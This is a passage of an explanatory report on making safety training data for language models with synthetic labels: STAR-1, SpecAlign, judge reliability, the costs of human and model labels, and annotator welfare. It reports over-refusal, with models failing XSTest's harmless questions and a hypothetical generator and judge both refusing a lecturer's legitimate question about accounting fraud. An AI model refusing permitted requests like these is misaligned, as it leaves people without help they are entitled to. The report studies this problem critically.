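The public datasets included BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, the source of many of the harmful questions in Anak Baik. The researchers looked for near-duplicates by checking for shared runs of words, similar vocabulary and similar meaning. They also removed requests that were too close to their planned test questions.

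GPT-4o sorted the remaining requests into eight categories, such as violence, privacy and criminal behaviour. The researchers had written a short policy for each category, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The policy on crime, for example, requires a refusal when someone wants instructions for committing a crime, but allows factual or historical explanations that would not help anyone repeat it. The researchers left out requests that fitted no category, which were grouped as "Other". Some of these were harmless, and others were borderline, such as requests about political topics that different countries treat differently. Like ETHICS, STAR-1 therefore lacks hard cases.

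DeepSeek-R1 received each request together with the matching policy. It was instructed to cite the relevant parts of the policy in its reasoning but leave the analysis out of its answer. In one row, a user wants to find out where witnesses live or work in order to threaten them. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 identifies the harassment policy, notes that the first section calls for a refusal, considers offering other information and decides against it. The answer is a brief refusal with a reminder to respect other people's safety. The finished row contains the request, the reasoning and the answer but not the policy, so a model trained on it has to learn to recall the rules.

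GPT-4o then gave each row separate marks out of 10 for safety, for applying only relevant rules, and for reasoning that is logical and matches the answer. Only about 6% of rows got 10 on all three.

To cut these 2,368 rows to 1,000, Wang and colleagues gave each row $x$ a discard score:

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{when } s < \bar{s} \text{ or } c < \bar{c} \\ s \times c & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

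Here $s$ is the share of all rows that come from the same source as $x$, $c$ is the share in the same category, and the bars mark averages. If a row's source supplies 30% of the rows and its category makes up 20%, its score is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. If the category makes up only 5%, well below average, the score is 0 and the row stays for now. A program repeatedly removes the row with the highest score until 1,000 remain. The score is used only for ranking, although the researchers call it a probability. Rows with the same source and category always tie, so the formula balances the dataset but doesn't pick the best rows within each group.

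The researchers fine-tuned five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the 1,000 rows. On four sets of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 40 percentage points. The smallest model's share rose from 35.8% to 90.3% and the largest model's from 68.4% to 96.1%. Average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell by 1.1 points. The 7-billion-parameter model lost the most, 3.0 points, while the largest model gained 1.3.

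Two models averaged 71.0% safe answers after training on SafeChain, an older collection of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning, and 91.8% after training on STAR-1. Some of the difference comes from using GPT-4o's marks to select examples. When the researchers trained the models on 1,000 examples from their own pool with an average mark of 7.7, they averaged 80.0% safe answers, about 12 points lower than with the top-scoring examples. That was still 13 points higher than with 1,000 random SafeChain examples. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the policies, since SafeChain's reasoning does not cite any. That is plausible, although the two collections may also differ in which requests they contain.

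Including written reasoning in the training data seems worthwhile only for reasoning models. When the researchers deleted it, three reasoning models lost an average of 18.5 points on the safety tests. Three ordinary chat models improved by 14.3 points without the reasoning and 10.7 points with it.

STAR-1's main weakness is over-refusal, which is unsurprising because every request in it is meant to be harmful. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, two of the trained models scored only 68.9%, with a partial refusal counting as half an answer. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording. For example, a request to email a virus to a boss became a request to email the boss a link with security tips. Adding 915 of these examples raised the XSTest score to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe answers from 94.0% to 90.3%. That trade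 is probably worthwhile for a general assistant.

Ordinary chat models, not just reasoning models, can write policy-based reasoning. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) used several copies of one such model, Mixtral 8x22B, with five policies. One copy identifies what the user might intend, and another drafts some reasoning and an answer. Further copies suggest corrections until they agree or run out of turns, and a final copy removes repetition and anything that contradicts the policies. Claude 3 Sonnet rated how closely the reasoning followed the policies at 4.27 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for a single attempt by Mixtral. Its rating of the answers rose only from 4.85 to 4.91, so the extra rounds are hard to justify for a dataset that will contain only answers.

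### From a long specification to preference pairs

Eight short policies fit easily into prompts, but a company's full specification can be much longer and contain conflicting rules. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from STAR-1's, describes a system of the same name that turns a long specification into preference pairs. The team based its rules on OpenAI's published specification.

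Each rule first received four tags, which record whether it encourages or forbids something, when it applies, what topic it covers, and which other rules have a similar meaning. The "when" tag has four stages: the model's basic identity, understanding the request, writing the content, and a final check. Two people assigned the stages by hand. GPT-4o-mini assigned the topics and labelled each rule as encouraging or forbidding. On two random samples of 64 rules, people agreed with the model about 95% of the time on topics and 98% on whether a rule encourages or forbids.

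A program then draws between 8 and 13 rules to make a small specification that could plausibly govern one product. It includes at least one rule from each stage, limits the share of encouragements, and favours a mix of topics and meanings. It also sorts the rules by priority to settle which one prevails in a conflict. Rules from earlier stages come first, and within a stage, prohibitions come before encouragements. The program breaks any remaining ties by putting rules with stated exceptions before those without, and then detailed rules before general ones.

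The next step is to find answers that break a rule. One model plans a situation that could test a rule, another writes a realistic request based on the plan, and a third answers it. Judging by the published prompts, the third model is not given the rules. GPT-5.2 then decides whether the answer breaks any of the rules. If it does not, the process is repeated, for up to five attempts in total.

An answer that violates a rule becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair. To produce the chosen answer, the model being trained responds to the same request with the specification in its prompt. DPO on these pairs then teaches the model to behave as if the specification were in its prompt, even when it is not. The published algorithm does not check whether the chosen answer complies with the specification.

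A model that rarely breaks the rules is a poor choice for producing the rejected answers. GPT-5.2 broke them too rarely to give many pairs, so Wang and colleagues used a model from the GLM family. It broke the rules more often, and the wording of its violations was closer to that of the compliant answers. The similar wording is useful because it leaves the rule violation as one of the few differences a model can learn from in training.

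The researchers made ten specifications, each with 277 to 720 pairs, and trained three models separately on each. GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 1 how well the answers followed each rule. The table shows average compliance across the ten specifications and the range of refusal rates on XSTest.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
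| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.80 | 27.8% | 25.1–28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 50.9% | 30.5–35.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 50.9% | 27.1–35.6% |

Compliance rose in all 30 cases, which is unlikely to be luck. The gains of up to 26.9% are relative, although the paper describes them as absolute. The largest was a rise from 0.52 to 0.66.

The refusal results are encouraging but rest on less data. Most of the scores for Qwen3 and GPT-oss are multiples of 1/59, which suggests the test had about 59 questions. A fall from 50.9% to 30.5% would then mean 12 fewer refusals. On FalseReject, another test of harmless requests, all three models improved under every specification. But the researchers also trained these models on about 4,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and compared their refusals only with those of the original models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from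 the Alpaca instructions rather than the specification.

### What people still decide

Bai and colleagues say they chose their rules in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group should develop such principles in future. The policies in STAR-1 are based on those of a few large companies. One short rule can shape hundreds of rows, so its wording deserves more care than any single label.

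*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the preference labels people have already given don't contain enough information on their own to work out the rules. In one of its examples, a user types a sentence with nonsense words, and both responses politely ask what it means. The annotator preferred the longer response, which could easily suggest the rule "be more detailed", but their written explanation was that the other response sounded dismissive.

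Bell and colleagues had a language model turn people's written reasons into candidate principles, then group and summarize those principles. They added principles from a survey about how AI should behave, because safety rarely comes up when people compare everyday answers from well-behaved models. Participants in their study preferred the resulting rules to a set inferred from labels alone. This method lets more people influence the rules, though the researchers still decide whose answers to include and how many principles to keep.

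People also have to settle conflicts between rules. Kumarage and colleagues point out that safety policies are often vague or contradictory. Constitutional AI leaves such conflicts unresolved because each comparison uses one randomly chosen principle, so the reward model learns a kind of average of the principles. SpecAlign's fixed order resolves them, but not always sensibly. Its first stage includes a rule against unsolicited personal comments about the user, and its third a rule against misleading users by withholding important information. Suppose a user wants help wording a complaint about a colleague, and the story suggests that the user started the quarrel. If both rules are in force, the first-stage rule takes priority, which favours not mentioning this to the user. Some people would agree, but this is a moral choice, and here the stage tags determine it.

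The third decision is what counts as a violation. In one SpecAlign example, a donor offers to rescue a struggling clinic if a private client gets priority. The model's answer says that medical need should come first, recommends being open about the decision, discusses the long-term effect on community trust, and suggests negotiating with the donor. GPT-5.2 marked this as a minor violation of a rule about "big-picture thinking" because the answer did not explicitly connect its points to the user's long-term goals. The judge was told to flag even subtle violations, so an answer that many readers would call good qualified as the rejected half of a pair. A slightly more lenient instruction could have changed the label.

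### When the generator and the judge share a misreading

Having a second model check the first one's work helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an accounting lecturer asks how companies manipulate their financial statements. STAR-1's policy on crime allows factual context, so a general explanation of common tricks seems acceptable. But if the first model applies the policy as a ban on any discussion of fraud methods, it will refuse. If the second model applies the policy the same way, it will give the refusal full marks and would have taken points off a helpful answer.

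The effect on a dataset can be large. If 50 of 1,000 answers are mistaken refusals of this kind, a judge that applies the rule correctly and catches nine out of ten will let 5 through, but one that makes the same error as the model that wrote the answers will let all 50 through. The two models will then appear to agree closely.

Using models from different companies reduces this risk, as STAR-1 does with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. It does not prevent errors that reach both models from an earlier step. In STAR-1, GPT-4o's choice of category determines which policy the writer and the judge receive. The reasoning about the threatened witnesses mentions only harassment, although the privacy policy also forbids finding someone's address. If GPT-4o had left out the privacy category, neither model would have received that policy. The refusal was still correct, but the models might answer a harder request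 wrongly.

A badly worded rule can do the same. One entry in SpecAlign's list requires the model to "say things that aren't true" where a reasonable user would not expect the truth. This was presumably meant to permit fiction or jokes, but it is worded as an instruction, so a judge that takes it literally could penalize an honest answer.

Safer-Instruct provides some evidence that a model does not repeat all its mistakes when it judges its own answers. GPT-4 had flagged the requests in that dataset as unsafe to answer. When the researchers tested it on a sample of them, it often answered anyway, and it later judged only 59.7% of its answers safe. It could recognize violations that it had failed to avoid, so self-checking is useful against such lapses. Claude 3 judged only 49.8% of the same answers safe, a difference of roughly 30 answers out of about 300. Some of these may be errors that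 GPT-4 missed, and others may only show that Claude 3 is stricter, but telling them apart would require human labels.

Wang and colleagues report no human check of the labels in STAR-1. Their safety results also do not rule out an overly strict reading of the policies, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test made up of harmful requests. Their weak result, on XSTest, is more informative about whether the policies were read too strictly.

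To check SpecAlign's labels, two doctoral students in computer science and GPT-5.2 independently rated whether the chosen answers followed the specification and the rejected ones broke it. All three agreed 93.7% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. The paper does not state how many pairs they rated or what share of the labels they confirmed. However, the agreement figures imply that about half the ratings were "compliant" and half "violation", as one would expect if the raters marked each answer separately and mostly confirmed its label.

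Wang and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as an independent rater, but their cost breakdown lists it as the judge that found the violations. Its agreement therefore adds little, and the useful evidence is that two people usually reached the same verdict. In a separate check of the compliance scores, the students saw GPT-4o-mini's score for each rule before saying whether they agreed, which makes agreement more likely. In a stronger test, the people who wrote the rules would label a few answers for each rule before seeing any model's verdict.

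## How much cheaper is a label, and what does the price leave out?

Published estimates of the savings from labelling with a language model range from about a third of the human price to more than 99%. The best figures come from related tasks, and they do not all measure the same thing.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's comparisons replace people's. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) priced comparisons between chatbot answers to a mix of questions, exercises and harmful requests. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), people and a model marked the opinions in German restaurant reviews, such as praise for the food. Lambert gives rough price ranges for preference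 data in general.

| Source | Year of prices | Task | Model price | Human price | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Choosing the better summary | $0.06 | $0.67 | One pair of summaries |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Comparing chatbot answers | ¥0.32 | ¥6.3 | Model: all nine answers to a request. Human: one pair of answers, with three annotators |
| Lambert | 2026 | Preference data in general | under $0.01 | about $1 to over $10 | One piece of feedback |
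| Donhauser and colleagues | 2026 | Marking opinions in reviews | $0.0025 (self-hosted) or $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | £0.41 | One sentence. Human: three crowdworkers |

### Why the ratios differ

The model's price of ¥0.32 covers nine answers, while the human price of ¥6.3 covers only two, so the 20-fold difference between them understates the gap. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and human labels for all of them would cost about ¥227, roughly 700 times the model's price. Li and colleagues instead give a total of about ¥150, which would fit two annotators per pair rather than three and lowers the ratio to about 470. Asking people to rank the nine answers could lower it further, because ranking takes far fewer than 36 comparisons.

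The choice of model can affect cost as much as the choice between a model and a person. Donhauser and colleagues budgeted about 10,000 tokens per sentence, presumably because their model read 30 worked examples and labelled each sentence five times. They estimated that labelling a sentence would cost at most $0.0025 with a self-hosted model (one run on the developer's own hardware) and $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive OpenAI model. If a pound is worth about $1.30, three crowdworkers cost about 210 times as much as the self-hosted model but only 1.5 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro.

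The length of the text also affects the ratio. Lee and colleagues used list prices rather than bills. For human labels, they applied Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words in an average post with its two summaries. For the model, they used OpenAI's GPT-4 rates, although Google's PaLM 2 did the labelling in their experiments. The model reads 830 tokens and writes 61 tokens of reasoning, then repeats the task with the summaries swapped, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. At 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written, the two passes cost just under 6 cents.

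That figure may be too low. In the procedure described, the model reads the post twice, first to write its reasoning and then, with the reasoning attached, to make its choice. Paying for both readings would raise the cost to about $0.11, and human labels would then cost six times as much instead of eleven.

Moral labelling often combines a short request with a long set of rules, which further narrows the price gap between human and model labels. A person can study the rules once and then label hundreds of requests, but a model normally receives them again with each request. At the same 2023 prices, a human label for a 50-word request would cost $0.11. A model label would cost about $0.026, roughly a quarter as much, if the model read the request with 800 tokens of rules and answered in one word.

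Model prices have fallen sharply since then. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, whereas Donhauser and colleagues assume between $0.05 and $0.25 per million for a self-hosted model in 2026. Lambert writes that the cost of human labour has stayed roughly constant, and gives ranges that imply a human label costs at least 100 times as much as a model's. These ranges are order-of-magnitude estimates with no published calculation, and the example model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

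The price per label also doesn't reflect whether the label is right. Human evaluators who checked the cheap labels of Li and colleagues found that only 58.6% picked the correct winner, when chance would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, the figure was 48%. Training on these labels lowered the share of answers that people found satisfactory by 4.58 percentage points, even though people more often preferred the new answers in direct comparisons. A more careful procedure cost only ¥0.03 more per request and raised accuracy to 68.35%. But most of that improvement came from giving the model the correct answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and no such answer key exists for moral labels.

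Annotators paid for human labels may use language models to produce them. Donhauser and colleagues told their annotators not to use outside help, but acknowledge that some may have used language models anyway.

### What experts charge

Most of these comparisons provide little evidence of the saving over expert labels. Donhauser and colleagues paid their crowdworkers £9 an hour. Lee and colleagues used the price of a general annotation service and say they did not account for the difference between experts and crowdworkers, for training annotators or for setting up the model. Li and colleagues do not describe their annotators' qualifications.

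The restaurant study included an expert, a doctoral student who had helped to make the original dataset, but it does not report what the work cost. The student spent several hours reviewing existing labels for 1,000 sentences and changed or removed about 7% of them. Labelling the sentences from scratch would have taken longer.

Models trained on the expert's labels did best overall. The advantage was small when the task was only to name the topic and the sentiment. A fine-tuned Llama model scored 86.4 with expert labels, 85.6 with crowd labels and 84.9 with model labels. When the task also required marking the exact words, it scored 71.5 with expert labels, 65.5 with crowd labels and 66.2 with model labels. Expertise may therefore be worth more for intricate moral labels, such as identifying which part of an answer breaks which rule, than for a simple yes or no.

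Job advertisements give some idea of what experts cost by the hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, reports a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for red-teaming and AI safety work open to US residents between 7 November and 4 December 2026. Medians on individual platforms ranged from $50 to $150. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, so this work is similar to moral labelling but not identical.

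Specialists can cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers. A year earlier, the platform Outlier was offering experts in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish $30 to $50, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Rates within a field also vary by platform. For law roles worldwide, AITraining.jobs found a median of $141 on one platform and $20 on another. All these rates are advertised, so experts may actually receive less.

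The price of a label depends on the expert's hourly rate and how long each item takes. At $90 an hour, a one-minute judgement costs $1.50 and one that takes three minutes and twenty seconds costs $5. The longer judgement would cost about $22 from a lawyer who charges $400 an hour. Having three experts label each item, as dataset makers often do with crowdworkers, would triple these figures.

### The cost of a usable example

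Developers also pay for work that label prices don't cover. Someone has to write the guidelines or prompts, an expert has to audit a sample of the labels, and some examples end up in the bin. The cost per usable example is

$$C = \frac{S + Np + Ae}{Ny}$$

Here $S$ is the set-up cost, $N$ is the number of examples labelled and $p$ is the price of each label. An expert audits $A$ items at a price of $e$ each. The yield $y$ is the share of labelled examples that remains after filtering, so $Ny$ is the number of usable examples.

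In an invented example, a developer spends $2,000 on set-up and $1,500 on 300 audits at $5 each. A synthetic label costs $0.01, but only 25% of the examples are usable, so the developer has to generate 20,000 to get 5,000 usable ones. Those labels cost $200, which brings the total to $3,700, or $0.74 per usable example. A crowd label costs $1.30 and every example is usable, so 5,000 labels cost $6,500. With the same set-up and audits, the total is $10,000, or $2.00 per usable example.

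The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The last column assumes that experts label everything at $5 an item, with the same set-up cost and no separate audit.

| Usable examples | Synthetic | Crowd | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.54 | $4.80 | $7.00 |
| 5,000 | $0.74 | $2.00 | $5.40 |
| 100,000 | $0.08 | $1.34 | $5.02 |

A crowd label costs 130 times as much as a synthetic one in this project, but in a dataset of 5,000 rows, a usable crowd example costs only 2.7 times as much as a usable synthetic one. At 100,000 rows the ratio is about 18. It cannot exceed 32.5, because the developer pays for four synthetic labels for every example kept. Developers of small datasets, such as Anak Baik and STAR-1, therefore save far less than one would expect from label prices alone.

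The cheapest model is therefore often a false economy. For 5,000 usable examples, a model that costs ten times as much, at $0.10 per label, would raise the cost per usable example only from $0.74 to $1.10, which could easily be worthwhile if the model made fewer mistakes. At $0.36 per label, the GPT-5.2 Pro estimate for restaurant reviews, the cost would be $2.14, slightly more than for crowd labels. A more capable model might also waste fewer examples. If it raised the yield to 50%, the cost at $0.36 per label would fall to $1.42.

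In the invented project, both methods are equally easy to set up, which may not be true. If testing prompts and filters cost $8,000 more than preparing instructions for crowdworkers, crowdworkers would be cheaper for any dataset of fewer than about 6,300 usable examples. A team that already has a working pipeline would spend less on prompts and filters than on instructions, since it could reuse most of its code.

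The gap between yields can also be much wider or narrower. STAR-1 kept about one in 41 requests after removing near-duplicates, and at that rate a one-cent label costs 41 cents per row kept. Some human labels are unusable too. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data company as costing about $500,000, with deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. If a fifth of the crowd labels in the invented project were unusable, the cost for 5,000 examples would rise from $2.00 to about $2.33.

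Some drawbacks are hard to put into the formula. According to Lambert, contracts with data companies often forbid the buyer from publishing the data by default, which is a serious problem for anyone building a public collection. Time also matters. The crowdworkers in the restaurant study finished each task within two days. The students, who worked for course credit instead of wages, took several weeks, and two of them misread the guidelines and marked topics as "neutral" when the sentence never mentioned them. Donhauser and colleagues kept these mistakes in the dataset to show what can go wrong, but a developer would have had to pay someone to find and correct them.

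### What annotators pay

Human labels are cheap partly because workers aren't paid for all their time. In a survey of 160 US data workers for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for that time. A worker paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week who also waited eight unpaid hours would average less than $12 an hour.

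A union helped run the survey, so the respondents may be unhappier with their jobs than average. Still, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half felt that the estimate was often too short to do the work accurately. Bad labels may therefore offset some of the saving on wages and training.

Pay can be far lower elsewhere. Dawn describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. It also reports that Remotasks, a subsidiary of the US data company Scale AI, pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI replied that it pays at least the minimum hourly wage in the countries where it operates. These accounts are hard to reconcile without payment records.

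Highly paid experts have more bargaining power but not necessarily more security. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more, but describes even the most elite trainers as expendable. A high hourly rate does not guarantee a good income if the work can stop at any time.

Moral labelling can also distress workers, because somebody has to read the harmful requests and answers. Workers who sued Scale AI said they had to talk with a chatbot about topics such as how to poison a person, according to court documents AFP saw. Some accused the company of exposing them to traumatic material without adequate safeguards. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases, but said it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time, and offers mental-health resources, including a support hotline.

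The effects on workers can be severe. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and then worked a second job posing as a chatbot in sexual conversations. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and is now an organizer for data workers. Reading written requests is probably less harmful than watching such videos all day, so these reports don't directly measure the risk of labelling instruction data. But they do show that a price of a few cents per label leaves out possible harm to the workers.

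Model labels can spare people much of this exposure. If half of the 100,000 examples in the invented project were harmful, crowdworkers labelling the full set would read 50,000 harmful examples. An expert auditing a random sample of 300 model labels would read about 150. Using model labels could reduce distress much more than it reduces spending.

Some human exposure to harmful content remains. People such as the crowdworkers for Constitutional AI were exposed earlier, when they wrote or labelled the data that the models learned from. An audit that focuses on the most harmful items would also expose its expert to more of them than a random sample would.

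However, automated labelling could also reduce workers' income. In the US survey, 25% of workers relied on public assistance, so even a modest drop in paid hours could hurt them. More than a third believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. This belief doesn't show that work has been lost, but the fear is reasonable when a model can produce the same kind of label for a cent. In Nairobi, nearly everyone Koebler spoke to had worked as a data labeller or content moderator, or knew someone who had. Demand may also be moving towards people with specialist qualifications. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, the platform that supplied the crowdworkers for the restaurant study.

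Neither argument is decisive for every row, because the most disturbing requests are often the easiest to label. Human judgement is more useful for cases like the accounting lecturer's question about fraud, which are difficult but rarely upsetting. A developer could leave the obvious and graphic cases to a model and pay people well to label the disputed ones. In the 5,000-row project, paying crowdworkers double the usual rate to label 500 disputed examples would add $1,300, bringing the total to $5,000. That is half the cost of having crowdworkers label everything at the usual rate.

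## What does the same money buy, human labels or synthetic ones?

Dividing a budget by the price of a label gives the number of labels it can buy, but not how well a model trained on them will behave. Measuring that requires training some models on human labels and others on synthetic ones, then testing them in the same way. Two studies from 2026 did this, one on hostile TikTok comments and the other on helpful answers and summaries of Reddit posts. Neither used moral instruction data, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

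### Labelling the same comments twice

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, wanted a small classifier that could find hostility towards immigrants without flagging ordinary criticism of immigration policy. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and removed duplicates, comments in other languages and comments with no real content, such as strings of emoji. From the remaining 277,902 comments, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, picked out the 25,974 related to immigration.

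Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of the 25,974 comments. Three to six people judged each of 1,200 comments, and their majority verdicts became the gold set. The other 3,800 comments got one human label each and served as training data. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974, including the same 3,800. The researchers then trained four small language models as classifiers on each set of labels, repeated every training run ten times, and tested the classifiers against the gold set.

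In an early trial, ten crowdworkers were asked only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and they barely agreed (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). Hakimi and colleagues therefore asked two questions instead, first whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration at all, and second whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes. One commenter wrote, in German, that they had been a foreigner for 50 years and had never been unemployed or received a cent. Six different workers labelled this comment, and all of them answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

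Agreement in the main study was better but still moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.43 and 0.49. An expert who relabelled 120 gold comments without seeing the crowd's labels agreed with the majority on 88% of them. The gold set therefore seems a reasonable standard, although the expert agreed with the majority on only 72% of the comments on which the crowd had disagreed.

GPT-5.2 received the same two questions and the same guidelines. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile comments and for all others, so the rarer hostile comments count as much as the rest.

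| Classifier | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4.10) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With 3,800 labels from each source, human and GPT-5.2 labels gave almost the same results on three of the four classifiers, and the GPT-5.2 labels gave better results on ModernGBERT. Using all 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels gave better results than the human labels on three of the four, but the extra labels made german-bert worse.

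A model's labels can match human ones even on a human-labelled test, because each human training label came from just one of six people, and their standards differed. In the main round, the strictest marked 37% of comments as hostile and the most lenient 16%. Majority voting evens out these differences in the gold set, but they remain in the training set. GPT-5.2 at least applied a single standard. Three human labels per comment would probably have made better training data, at about three times the price.

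The $316 figure somewhat overstates the cost of the human labels. Hakimi and colleagues divided their total bill of $416 by 5,000 comments, but more than half of the 8,150 individual judgements went into the gold set. Dividing by judgements instead gives about 5 cents per label and $194 for the 3,800 training labels. The large set of model labels would then cost about a seventh as much as the human set, rather than an eleventh, and it still does better on three classifiers. Even 5 cents is very low for a human label, and it was possible only because the comments were short. In the main round, the workers made 6,650 judgements in 18 paid hours, or about one every ten seconds.

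Human labelling costs less if people label only the most informative comments. The researchers tested four methods of choosing these, such as picking the comments the classifier was least sure about, but none reliably beat random selection. With 530 human labels, which cost $44, ModernGBERT scored 0.703 when comments were selected by classifier uncertainty and 0.677 when they were selected at random. Both scores are well below what $28 of model labels achieved.

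Like GPT-5.2, the open model Qwen3.5 produced usable labels. Classifiers trained on its labels were about as good as those trained on human labels. Labelling all the comments with it would cost about $73 on rented hardware. Turning off its written reasoning cut the cost to $7 and changed the classifiers' scores by at most 0.008.

### Where the model's labels went wrong

The results of Hakimi and colleagues support their claim that the advantage of model labels depends on the two-question form, but only for small datasets. When GPT-5.2 answered a single question instead, the four classifiers trained on 3,800 of its labels scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower, and all did worse than with human labels. But with 24,774 single-question labels, the same three classifiers again beat their human-trained versions, and ModernGBERT scored 0.751.

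The two prompts also contained different rules. The single-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, while the second question in the other prompt was about how a comment portrays people. Some of the improvement may come from a better definition rather than from splitting the question. The effect on individual topics was large. Among comments about welfare and economic competition, the share that GPT-5.2 marked as hostile fell from 62% to 34%, almost exactly the human rate.

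Comments about border control remained a problem under both prompts. GPT-5.2 marked them as hostile more often than the crowdworkers did, by 49 percentage points when the prompt asked two questions and 45 when it asked one. Qwen3.5 did worse. Hakimi and colleagues suspect that the models react to border vocabulary in a negative comment, whatever the writer's view of immigrants.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the guidelines. The full text of the second question counts demands for stricter borders as negative portrayal, so a model that marks such a demand as hostile is following the written rule. The crowdworkers read the same rule but often seem to have ignored it, perhaps because they thought it went too far. They also disagreed among themselves, with an alpha of 0.06 on the 13 border comments in the gold set. The expert sided with the more lenient reading, noting that some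 comments took a restrictive position without clearly insulting anyone. If that is the intended standard, the guidelines need correcting, and a better model would not help.

Border comments were too few to change the overall scores much. A moral dataset with the same fault could still do harm, because a chatbot trained on it might refuse to help someone argue for a lawful policy.

The classifiers trained on model labels also made their mistakes more confidently. With human labels, 2% to 14% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 11% to 30% with the large set of GPT-5.2 labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5 labels. Many moderation teams have people review only the cases that a classifier is unsure about, so they would miss more of these errors. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, because the human set was much smaller. The six human labellers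 also had different standards, and the resulting contradictory labels tend to make a classifier less sure of everything.

### Equal budgets for preference pairs

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic labels at fixed budgets. The study used three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), which can predict text but have not yet learned to follow instructions. Each model went through SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the preference pairs.

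The human pairs came from existing collections. For the synthetic ones, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a conversation in the voice of a randomly chosen persona and gave two answers to the last message. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then chose between the answers 32 times, with their order shuffled, and the majority choice became the label. For summarization, the Llama model wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries of it.

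A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, while the researchers put the price of a human pair at $1.30. The same budget therefore buys far more synthetic pairs than human ones. The synthetic figures in this table are calculated from those prices.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
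| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scored a trained model by comparing that model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with the answers people preferred in the original human data. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on both tasks. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 0.876 to 0.794 when the synthetic budget reached $1,000, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that once a model has seen tens of thousands of examples from one small generator, further examples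 contain little new information.

Models trained on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, performed about as well as they had before training. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 0.41 before training to 0.20 after training on 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to recover.

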